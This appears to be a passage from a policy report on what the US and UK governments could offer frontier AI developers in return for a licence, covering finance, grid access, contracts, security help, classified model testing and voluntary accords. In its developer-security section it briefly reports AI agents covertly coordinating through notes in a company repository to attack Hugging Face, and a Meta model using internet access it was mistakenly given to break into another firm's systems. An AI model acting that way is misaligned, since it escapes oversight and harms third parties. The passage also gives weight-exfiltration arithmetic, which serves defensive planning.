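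The company that signs the lease may also not be an AI developer. Brookfield builds data centres and rents them out, and in July it was still talking to possible users of the Paducah campus. If Brookfield promised that officials could test every model on the site, it would have to include the same promise in its contracts with developers, and a developer that disliked the term could rent elsewhere.

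### Loan guarantees and the OpenAI "backstop"

A loan guarantee is a promise by the government to repay a lender if the borrower cannot. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion for ten years, and a guarantee lowers its interest rate from 8% to 5.5%. The developer saves $250 million a year, or $2.5 billion in total. If there is a one-in-five chance that it defaults and the government then recovers half of the money, the expected cost to taxpayers is:

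0.2 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $1 billion

The gap between what the guarantee is worth and what it costs is smaller than it seems. Lenders charge extra for loans that are likely to fail together, and loans for data centres would probably do so if demand for AI collapsed. Taxpayers would take on that risk without being paid for it, and the losses would come when tax revenue was probably falling too.

Such help would be unpopular, as OpenAI found in November 2025. The company had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that a federal "backstop" could make the financing cheaper. She withdrew the word the same day. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, said the government would not bail out AI companies, since others would replace any that failed. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres.

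The denial was narrower than it sounded. Altman said that OpenAI had discussed guarantees for chip factories, and a week before the conference the company had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to data centres and servers. OpenAI evidently thought that public money would be useful, though it was offering to accept very few conditions in return. It would at least be willing to discuss accepting a licence in exchange for financial support.

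Trump's July 2025 order directs the Commerce Department to set up financial support for large projects, which could include loans, guarantees, grants and tax breaks. The government also helps AI companies indirectly by supporting their electricity suppliers. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy for twenty years. Microsoft benefits from the loan, but the borrower, Constellation, has no AI models for the government to set conditions on.

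### What a year's earlier grid connection is worth

In many places, even a company with plenty of money has to wait years to connect a large data centre to the grid. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the federal energy regulator to write national rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts. He proposed that these users pay for all the grid upgrades they make necessary, and that those willing to cut their consumption on request have their connections studied faster, perhaps within 60 days. These conditions protect the grid and are unrelated to AI safety.

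To see what a faster connection might be worth, suppose a company is building a one-gigawatt site and the power will arrive a year after the buildings are ready. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) reported a Brookfield estimate that 30% of the $100 billion at Paducah would go on construction and power, and the rest on equipment. The example uses those proportions and makes these assumptions:

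- The site costs as much per gigawatt as Paducah, or $55.6 billion. Construction and power take $16.7 billion of that, and chips and other equipment take $38.9 billion.
- Investors want a return of 10% a year, so idle assets cost the company 10% of their price.
- The equipment loses a fifth of its original value each year, whether it is running or not.
- Once it is running, the site earns $2 billion a year beyond all its costs, including the investors' 10%.
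- Temporary gas generators, if the company can get them, cost $50 more per megawatt-hour than power from the grid.

| Situation | Calculation ($ billions) | Value of power a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| The company has not yet paid for the equipment | 10% of 16.7, plus 2 | $3.7 billion |
| The equipment is sitting in the building | 3.7, plus 10% of 38.9, plus a fifth of 38.9 | $15.3 billion |
| Temporary generators are available | 8.76 million megawatt-hours × $50 | $0.4 billion |

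The first row best fits a project still being planned, because few companies would take delivery of $39 billion of equipment a year too early. The extra profit of $2 billion is the weakest assumption. If the site only covered its costs, the earlier connection would be worth $1.7 billion, and if the extra profit were $5 billion, it would be worth $6.7 billion.

The third row limits the other two, because no company would give up $3.7 billion to avoid a delay that it could avoid with generators for $0.4 billion. Developers are already turning to their own generators. The Savannah River plan pairs a one-gigawatt data centre with about two gigawatts of its own generation, starting with gas, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. But manufacturers of large gas turbines have long waiting lists too, so many companies cannot count on avoiding the delay this way.

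The developer in the earlier illustration needed $3 billion of benefits before it would accept a licence. A single grid connection could be worth that much, unlike a liability cap or three years of relief from state laws. It is the strongest material inducement a government has, provided the company would otherwise have to wait for one.

However, the federal government would find it hard to give licensed developers faster grid connections. Utilities and regional operators control most connections, and federal law forbids them to give any customer an undue preference. Congress would probably have to change the law before a developer could move up the queue by accepting an AI licence. The government has more freedom with the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned utility that serves Oak Ridge and whose power also reaches xAI's machines in Memphis.

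Giving one site an earlier grid connection can delay another. If the line can carry only one more gigawatt, connecting the developer a year sooner makes a factory or a rival data centre wait a year longer, and its loss could be as large as the developer's gain. The government can offer faster connections without much loss to the public only if it adds capacity or persuades existing users to free some up.

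Britain has gone further in using electricity to attract developers. In its AI Growth Zones, announced in January 2025, the government helps data centres get planning permission and power. It looked for sites that could have at least 500 megawatts by 2030, and chose Culham in Oxfordshire as the first zone. The government also owns the operator that manages the national queue for grid connections, so it can favour these sites more directly than the US government could.

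In November 2025 it added a discount on electricity, to begin in 2027, of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, where wind farms often produce more than the grid can carry south. A 500-megawatt data centre running all year would save:

500 × 8,760 hours × £24 = £105 million

The criteria for the zones concern power, land, planning and benefits to the area, not the safety of models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, and the government could have made such an agreement a condition of the discount at very little cost. But a developer that only rents space in a zone might not receive the discount, and most frontier developers could build in another country instead.

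### Government contracts

A government that cannot supply what developers need might still be a customer they want to keep, but its contracts can be small compared with their revenue. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI expected its annualized revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of that year. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, it would have amounted to about 1% of that revenue.

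The civilian deals brought developers almost no money. OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to federal agencies for $1 for a year, Google charged each agency 47 cents, and xAI charged 42 cents. The companies presumably hoped that civil servants would get used to the products and that agencies would later pay full price. Officials have a little influence because access to two million federal employees is worth something to a company, but a developer would lose almost no revenue by giving up a $1 contract.

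An agency can set conditions on a purchase by writing them into its invitation to sellers. The winning seller agrees to them, and the agency can withhold payment or end the contract if the seller breaks them. Trump used this method in July 2025, when he ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet his standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. Under that order, if an agency cancels a contract because the seller failed to fix a breach, the seller has to pay for removing the system. An agency could require a safety licence in the same way, and the president could order agencies to do so without waiting for Congress.

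A condition on a government contract binds only companies that want the sale. Suppose a $200 million contract would bring a developer $100 million in profit. The developer would agree to share its safety tests with the government if that cost $20 million, but it would refuse a licence that cost $5 billion. The agency would then have to buy from someone else or do without. The seller might also meet the condition only for the version it sells to the government, so that agency staff use a heavily tested model while the public continues to use a different one.

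The government could strengthen the incentive by requiring its contractors to use only licensed models in their federal work. It spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts of all kinds, so a developer that refused a licence could lose business with banks, engineers and aircraft makers. Much of the loss Anthropic feared from the Pentagon's ban was indirect in this way. But courts blocked President Biden's attempt to require vaccinations for contractors' employees, partly because they doubted that purchasing law gave him that power. A rule about which models contractors use for government work would be easier to defend in court than a rule about everything the developer sells.

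Officials may also want fewer restrictions on the AI they use themselves, as the Pentagon did with Claude. A purchasing office's job is to get useful products at a good price, so if it required a licence, it would be tempted to grant exceptions whenever the best product came from an unlicensed seller.

### What the public would pay

A government would have to spend tens of billions of dollars to buy developers enough compute for them to notice, and the same money could pay for a very large number of inspectors. Public spending on AI might also take money from other programs, although Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

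Data centres could raise electricity bills for people nearby. The Paducah campus would use as much power as 1.35 million homes, by WTOP News's rule of thumb that a gigawatt supplies about 750,000. The developers plan to build more generation than they need and sell the rest to the grid, which could bring prices down. But the new plant will compete with others for gas, and if a data centre closes early, other customers may have to pay for the lines the utility built for it. Kentucky's regulator still has to approve the power agreement, and could demand a long contract or a large deposit to protect other customers.

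The benefit may also work against the purpose of the licence. If each of the 500,000 chips at a one-gigawatt site performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the site could reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier model in a little over two days:

10²⁶ ÷ (500,000 × 10¹⁵) = 200,000 seconds

Connecting a data center to the grid a year early gives its owner time to train many more large models and gives the licensing authority less time to learn how to test them. Supporters can reply that the chips would otherwise run somewhere else, perhaps under no conditions. That is a fair answer if the company has another site ready, but if it doesn't, the early connection speeds up the work the government wanted to control.

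Close partnerships can make officials reluctant to use their powers. AMD helped to pay for the Lux supercomputer, and about half of its time will be available to the company, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. That seems a reasonable trade for a chip maker. It would be more awkward if federal scientists relied on a frontier developer for models and computing credits, because suspending the developer's licence might interrupt their work.

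The government already provides much of what it could have offered in exchange for licensing. Developers can get federal land, faster permits and defence contracts without a licence, and nobody asked Genesis's partners to accept one. Officials can add conditions to new agreements more easily than to existing ones. As of July 2026, the government had chosen Amentum only to negotiate a lease for the Savannah River site. Until both sides sign it, officials can ask for the right to test the models that will run there.

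## Help with security and access to classified threat information

Even a frontier developer with very good security engineers cannot buy information about a foreign intelligence service's plans. If a foreign government bribes a technician at one of the developer's data centres, American counterintelligence officers may find out long before the company does. The developer's model weights are also unusually easy to carry off because they are a file, and a thief who copies that file can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

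The size of the file helps the defender a little. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A connection carrying 1.25 gigabytes a second could send that out of the building in 27 minutes. If the company lets only 1 megabyte a second leave the machines that hold the weights, the theft takes far longer:

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days

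A limit of one megabyte a second still lets through roughly 170,000 words of text each second, so the model can keep answering customers, and it gives the security team three weeks to notice a theft. But it doesn't stop an employee who walks out with a drive, or an intruder who takes control of the equipment that enforces the limit. How much more security the company needs depends on who is trying to get in.

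### Five levels of security

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the government, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
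| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable services | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

At the fifth level, the aim is only that the company "could plausibly" stop the attack. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to turn that level into detailed requirements, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, so a company has to expect them to know of flaws in its chips and software that its own engineers don't. It would have to isolate the machines holding the weights from ordinary networks, closely monitor the very few people allowed near them, and inspect hardware before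 installing it. Some of this depends on suppliers. *Security Architecture*, a document on how to meet the standard, warns that chip makers need years to develop new security features, so developers have to approach them early.

Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security agencies. A company can hire people to attack its systems with every published method, but it needs an agency's help with unpublished methods, because only an agency that uses them knows what to look for. Nevo has since proposed, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, staff checks and buildings.

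Perfect protection for the weights would still leave the techniques and design knowledge used to train a model open to theft. A RAND follow-up extends the scale to cover these. They are much harder to guard because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A rival intelligence service that recruited one senior researcher might learn enough to save its own country's developers months of work.

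### Where the companies stand

Developers do not announce which level they have reached, and the available evidence is not encouraging. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, noted that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware, including laptops, but predicted that companies would move them into data centres. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened security for a new model and said the measures were aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers. It excluded state operations that specifically targeted the company, which suggests its security was around RAND's third level at best.

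The incidents of 2026 give a different kind of evidence about developers' security. OpenAI's researchers traced the attack on Hugging Face in July back to early May, when agents began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. If agents could use the company's own systems to coordinate for weeks, a careful spy might have gone unnoticed too, although this attack was not a theft of weights. Meta had a similar problem through an outside testing firm, Irregular, which misconfigured an evaluation and gave a Meta model internet access. The model used that access to break into another company's systems.

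### The help on offer

American and British agencies already provide every form of help a developer might want, though mostly to other kinds of organisation.

| Help | United States | Britain | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration tests, in which friendly experts try to break in | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for infrastructure operators; National Security Agency (NSA) for defence contractors | Private testers approved by the National Cyber Security Centre | Voluntary; free in America, while British customers pay the testers |
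| Staff vetting | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | UK Security Vetting | Only for jobs that need it, with a government sponsor |
| Counterintelligence | FBI | National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5 | Free advice and warnings |
| Secure facilities | Agencies approve rooms on company premises | Government approves company sites | Work on secrets for the government; the company normally pays |
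| Incident response | CISA and the FBI | National Cyber Security Centre, for the most serious attacks | Voluntary; most victims also hire private experts |

Vetting is the clearest example of security help that a company cannot provide for itself. An employer can check references and criminal records, but it cannot search intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met a foreign agent. *Security Architecture* describes a five-tier system of private checks and calls it the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance programs". A government could vet the few hundred people with access to a developer's weights at modest cost, and the company would benefit greatly. But the government would then also decide whom the company could employ in its most important jobs, as it did with reactor engineers in the 1950s.

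Government penetration tests may be less useful than developers hope. Private testing firms can already simulate attacks up to the level of a good criminal gang, and an agency would hesitate to use its best methods on a company whose engineers could record them. The NSA might avoid revealing its methods by telling the company which component to replace without explaining why.

Government help with incident response depends on how many experts are free. CISA also has to help hospitals, water systems and local governments, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer has asked whether it has enough people and money for that. A developer with $10 billion to spend can hire its own responders. The agencies would help it more by telling it who the attacker was and where else the same attacker had been.

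### How a secret reaches a company

Suppose an American agency has a source inside a foreign intelligence service, and the source reveals that the service is paying a contractor who maintains the cooling system at a developer's data centre. To pass on the full story, the government normally has to go through these steps:

1. An agency sponsors the company for a clearance. The company cannot simply apply for one.
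2. Investigators examine the company's ownership. If foreigners have real influence over it, the company has to accept restrictions on them. Its most senior managers need clearances too.
3. Investigators examine the individual employees. They normally have to be American citizens, and they sign an agreement never to reveal what they learn.
4. The company builds a secure room, or uses a government one. People leave their phones outside, and the walls and doors have to meet an official standard against eavesdropping.
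5. An official shows the cleared employee as much as he or she needs to know for the job.

Getting clearance can be slow. Anthropic's took eighteen months, and an attack using a bribed contractor could be over in less time than that.

The developer's head of security now knows about the contractor but can't tell the uncleared manager who runs the building. If she dismisses the contractor immediately, the foreign service may realize that somebody talked, and the agency may lose its source. Agencies often deal with this by writing a second version of the warning that leaves out how they know. Here, it might advise the company to review who can enter the cooling plant at night. The manager can act on that without a clearance, but a busy manager who doesn't know the reason may put it off.

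Technical warnings are easier to share. An agency can give a company a list of internet addresses that attackers use, and the company's engineers can block those addresses without knowing how the agency found them. A developer would therefore get much of the benefit of classified access from unclassified warnings, provided that someone in government was assigned to write them quickly.

### Threat data in return for incident reports

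The Pentagon has run an exchange of this sort with its contractors for more than a decade. A company that joins the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program signs an agreement and receives warnings about the methods attackers are using against the defence industry, including classified warnings if it has the necessary clearance. In 2024 the Pentagon opened the programme to contractors without clearances.

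Companies are required to give the government some of the information they share. Defence contracts that involve sensitive information require the company to report a cyber incident within 72 hours, preserve copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days and hand over any malicious software it finds. Analysts at the Pentagon's cybercrime centre study the software, remove the victim's name and warn the other members. If ten companies each discover and share a different method of attack in a year, each learns about nine others.

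An AI version could use the same terms, and the FRONTIER Act already has a 72-hour limit for reporting critical incidents. But the Pentagon can keep a victim anonymous because it has thousands of contractors. With only five frontier developers, a warning about an attack on a new type of training cluster would effectively identify the victim, so developers might report only what the rules required. An authority could reduce this problem by combining their reports with those of cloud companies and chip makers, which face many of the same attackers.

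Companies also worry that a report will end up in a lawsuit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces some of that risk. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the act protects companies from antitrust claims and from liability for monitoring their own systems, exempts shared information from public-records requests, and limits how agencies may use it. Companies also do not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege by sharing a document with officials. The act generally bars governments from using a shared report to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, so a licensing authority would need a separate reporting duty if it wanted to act on what it learned.

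Congress has let this protection lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from the end of January to 3 February 2026. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the February renewal was retroactive, but a company lawyer asked in October whether it was safe to share a report could not have known that it would be.

The law now runs until 11 December 2026. The House's annual defence bill would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations asked for that extension in a letter of 1 November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not begun debating its own defence bill by then. Rand Paul, the Republican senator who chairs the committee responsible, has been the main opponent of a long extension and wants changes to protect free speech, according to Federal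 News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). He will lose the chair when the Democrats take over in January.

One of the government's own AI projects depends on the law. In June, Trump ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, where AI companies, infrastructure operators and agencies find software flaws and distribute fixes. Industry associations told House leaders in July that the administration considered the project "fundamentally at risk" without the 2015 protections. These protections are a poor thing to offer developers in exchange for accepting a lasting licence, because every company already has them and Congress might let them expire in two weeks.

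### Testing models on secret subjects

Only the government can test whether a developer's model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon. The correct answers are Restricted Data, the legal category for atomic secrets, so the developer's staff cannot lawfully look them up, and outside experts with clearances cannot tell them.

In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude for nuclear risks in a classified setting. The agency's experts then drew on what they knew to write a list of warning signs that uncleared engineers were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to develop a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones, and announced in August 2025 that it was 96% accurate in early tests. The classifier is meant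 to let Claude answer a student who asks how reactors work but not someone who asks about weapon design.

This seems the best model for letting a developer benefit from secret knowledge, because the government keeps the secret and the company gets something it can use. It also cost little and did not require anyone to accept a licence.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models more broadly. The Commerce Department founded it as the AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST, reports more than 40 evaluations,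 including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

CAISI has otherwise had a bad year. In April it hired and fired a director within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. It has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent. If the government wants to offer developers the centre's help, Congress will have to give it enough money and staff to be useful to them.

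### The framework of August 2026

The June order also told officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that they finished it by the deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through it at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which agreed to it. The framework is not classified, but the White House has not published it.

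The terms therefore come from the order itself, which the White House did publish, and from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on it.

| Question | The published order | The framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability, as decided by the director of the NSA | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks; neither term has a clear definition |
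| When? | For up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release |
| How does the government protect the model? | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insiders and intellectual property | Storage in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses it |
| Who else gets it early? | Trusted partners, chosen by the developer and the government together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |
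| Open models? | No separate rule | Left out, with no restrictions once released |

One reported term, that employees would have limited access to a model during the review, is ambiguous. Nolan takes this to include the developer's own staff. If she is right, a company would have to stop or reduce its own use of its best model for up to 30 days. That could burden a developer whose engineers rely on the model to write code, but it would also make an unreleased model harder to steal or misuse.

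The company whose model can attack water utilities could submit the model for review on 30 January and still give it to its first trusted partners on 1 March. The review might persuade the company to improve the safeguards. But if officials were still worried and the company was not, it could release the model anyway.

Developers seem to get little security help in return. A May draft of the order would have encouraged AI companies and the government to share information about breaches, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The final order makes it policy to protect American intellectual property from theft, but it does not direct any agency to help developers guard their model weights. The unpublished framework may include more help.

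The companies' reasons for taking part are probably political. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said they want to be in the government's "good graces". That is easy to believe after the orders against Anthropic. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported a more positive account from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

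The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November, would make the review compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review them and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This requirement is much closer to a licence than the FRONTIER Act is, and the bill offers companies nothing for accepting it.

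### Could the government withhold this help?

Security help is hard to withhold from a company that refuses a licence, because the company is not the only victim of a theft. Suppose that government help would cut the chance of a foreign state stealing a developer's weights from 10% to 4% a year. A theft would cost the developer $10 billion in lost advantage and the public $50 billion, through attacks carried out with the stolen model. All these figures are invented. Each year, withholding the help would cost them:

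Company: 0.06 × $10 billion = $600 million

Public: 0.06 × $50 billion = $3 billion

Withholding help from an unlicensed company would hurt the public five times as much as it hurt the company. The company can work this out too, so it would expect officials to help it with or without a licence. An FBI director who knew that a developer's contractor had been bribed, but kept quiet because the developer had no licence, would struggle to explain that to Congress.

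A more careful offer would give specific warnings to all developers and reserve other help for licensees, such as permanent liaison officers, government vetting and advice on designing secure buildings. If the warnings alone achieved two thirds of the reduction in risk, the other help would be worth $200 million a year to the company. At that rate, it would take fifteen years to add up to the $3 billion that the developer in the earlier illustration wanted before accepting a licence. The public would still lose $1 billion a year for as long as the company refused a licence.

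The same problem applies to testing AI models for nuclear risks. If officials stopped helping an unlicensed developer with its filter, the public would be at greater risk than the developer's shareholders.

Developers also have security information they could withhold. On 2 December the NSA disclosed that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries that weaken some current encryption systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then backed its call to upgrade those systems, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). The next day, officials met with companies that had signed the White House accord and repeated that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A government that cut a developer off from threat data might lose early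 notice of such discoveries.

Clearances for commercial work are easier to refuse. An unlicensed developer that could not get its staff cleared for classified contracts would lose those sales, but this would do relatively little harm to the public, at least while other suppliers existed. Courts have long accepted that nobody has a right to a clearance, although the First Amendment ruling in Anthropic's favour suggests that officials could not refuse one to punish criticism.

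Security help may be more useful for reducing the cost of a licence. A licensing authority would probably want developers to reach at least the fourth of RAND's security levels. If government vetting, designs and advice saved a company $500 million of the $2 billion needed to reach that level, the company would find the licence easier to accept. The public would also benefit from the better security, without anyone having to threaten to leave the model weights unguarded.

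### What secrecy costs

The August framework shows how quickly secrecy spreads to information that doesn't seem to need it. Classifying the tests makes sense because a published list of questions about cyberattacks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. It is much harder to see why the public should not know how long a review lasts or who conducts it. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked for the framework to be published.

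Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that smaller companies that were not at the briefing may not volunteer their models because they know too little about the process. Developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed ones with the government's apparent approval. That approval may be worth more to the large developers than any help with security, and it puts their competitors at a disadvantage.

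Clearances would divide a developer's workforce. Many of the leading researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, and most of them could not get a clearance. Suppose an agency uses a classified method to find a dangerous ability in a company's model, and fifteen of the forty people on the model's safety team are foreign. The company may have to exclude those fifteen from the discussion, even if one of them designed the safeguard that failed. Some would move to a company or country where they could do their whole job. Britain can clear some foreign nationals who have lived there long enough, which suggests that the American restriction is partly a policy choice.

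Classified reviews also limit outside scrutiny. When CAISI published its evaluations, academics could look for mistakes in them. If a classified review now concludes that a model is safe, they have to take the government's word for it, and neither the government nor the company has to disclose that the review took place. Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace government reviews because they lack the clearances. That is true for tests involving nuclear weapons, but testers need no clearance to find out whether a model deceives its users or helps them commit fraud. A licensing authority could keep those tests public.

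The NSA has a more serious conflict of interest. It protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown software flaws helps with both. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), and its director decides which models the review covers. If the NSA finds a flaw through a developer's model, it has to choose between getting the flaw repaired and keeping it for its own operations. It might also be slow to recommend stronger safeguards if its analysts wanted the model without them. The December warning about encryption is evidence against this concern, since the NSA made the problem public when it could have tried to exploit it quietly.

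In PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the discretion given to the NSA's director a "dangerous precedent". He fears that officials could use it against companies in conflict with the administration, a concern also reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge, "where it can be seen and questioned". Such an agency could still ask the NSA to run the classified tests, but it would have to publish its own decision on the model. The NSA would provide evidence instead of deciding whether to release a product it hoped to use.

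## Tying the benefits to an enforceable licence

A company could accept any of these benefits and then break the promise it made in return. Two existing agreements show how much a promise achieves without a licence. Six American companies signed the first at the White House in September 2026, and no law backs it. The second, the European Union's code of practice, helps developers comply with a law that binds them whether or not they sign.

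### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits on one page. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised to:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they do not hack into other systems;
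- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The government promised nothing in return, and the signatories conceded only that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. The companies probably benefited politically, since the president supported what he called "self-policing" while Congress was considering compulsory rules.

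The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The Federal Trade Commission might provide some enforcement, because it has treated broken privacy promises as deception and could treat a promised audit that never happened the same way. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is already investigating several AI companies.

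On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Clayton said that the force had settled a "protocol and path" for carrying out the accord at its first meeting, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

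CNA reported that members of the Force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that date too, so a company whose committee did not meet could say that it had tried. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and standards for the audits still have to be developed. The auditors may therefore start work before those standards exist.

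If the company with the model that can attack water utilities had signed the accord, it should have an auditor and a board committee by 1 March. If the auditor found the safeguards weak, the committee would be expected to make sure the company improved them, but the company would not have to tell the government or postpone the release.

### The European code of practice

Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU's code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The European Commission published it in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for developers of the most advanced models.

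Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, companies that sign the code get easier treatment. A signatory can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the code, and officials mainly check whether it is following it. A company that refuses to sign has to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to test its models. The Commission may reduce a signatory's fine to reflect the commitments the company has carried out.

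Signatories had a further advantage until August 2026. When the European Commission released the code, it explained that its supervisory body, the AI Office, would assume they were acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned that this could create a two-tier system, because companies that did not sign got no such protection.

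The reduction in fines is probably worth little to a company that expects to obey the law. Suppose a company has worldwide turnover of €100 billion, so that its largest possible fine is 3% of that, or €3 billion. If it sees a 2% chance each year of a fine that size, and thinks signing would halve the amount, signing saves it:

0.02 × €3 billion × 0.5 = €30 million a year

That might persuade a company to sign a code it mostly follows already, but not to accept a duty that would cost it billions.

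The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

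Meta still has to obey the Act, but it has suffered no visible disadvantage from refusing the code. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers about safety, security and outside evaluation. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not named the companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Meta has had to answer more questions than Google.

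### What the agreements added

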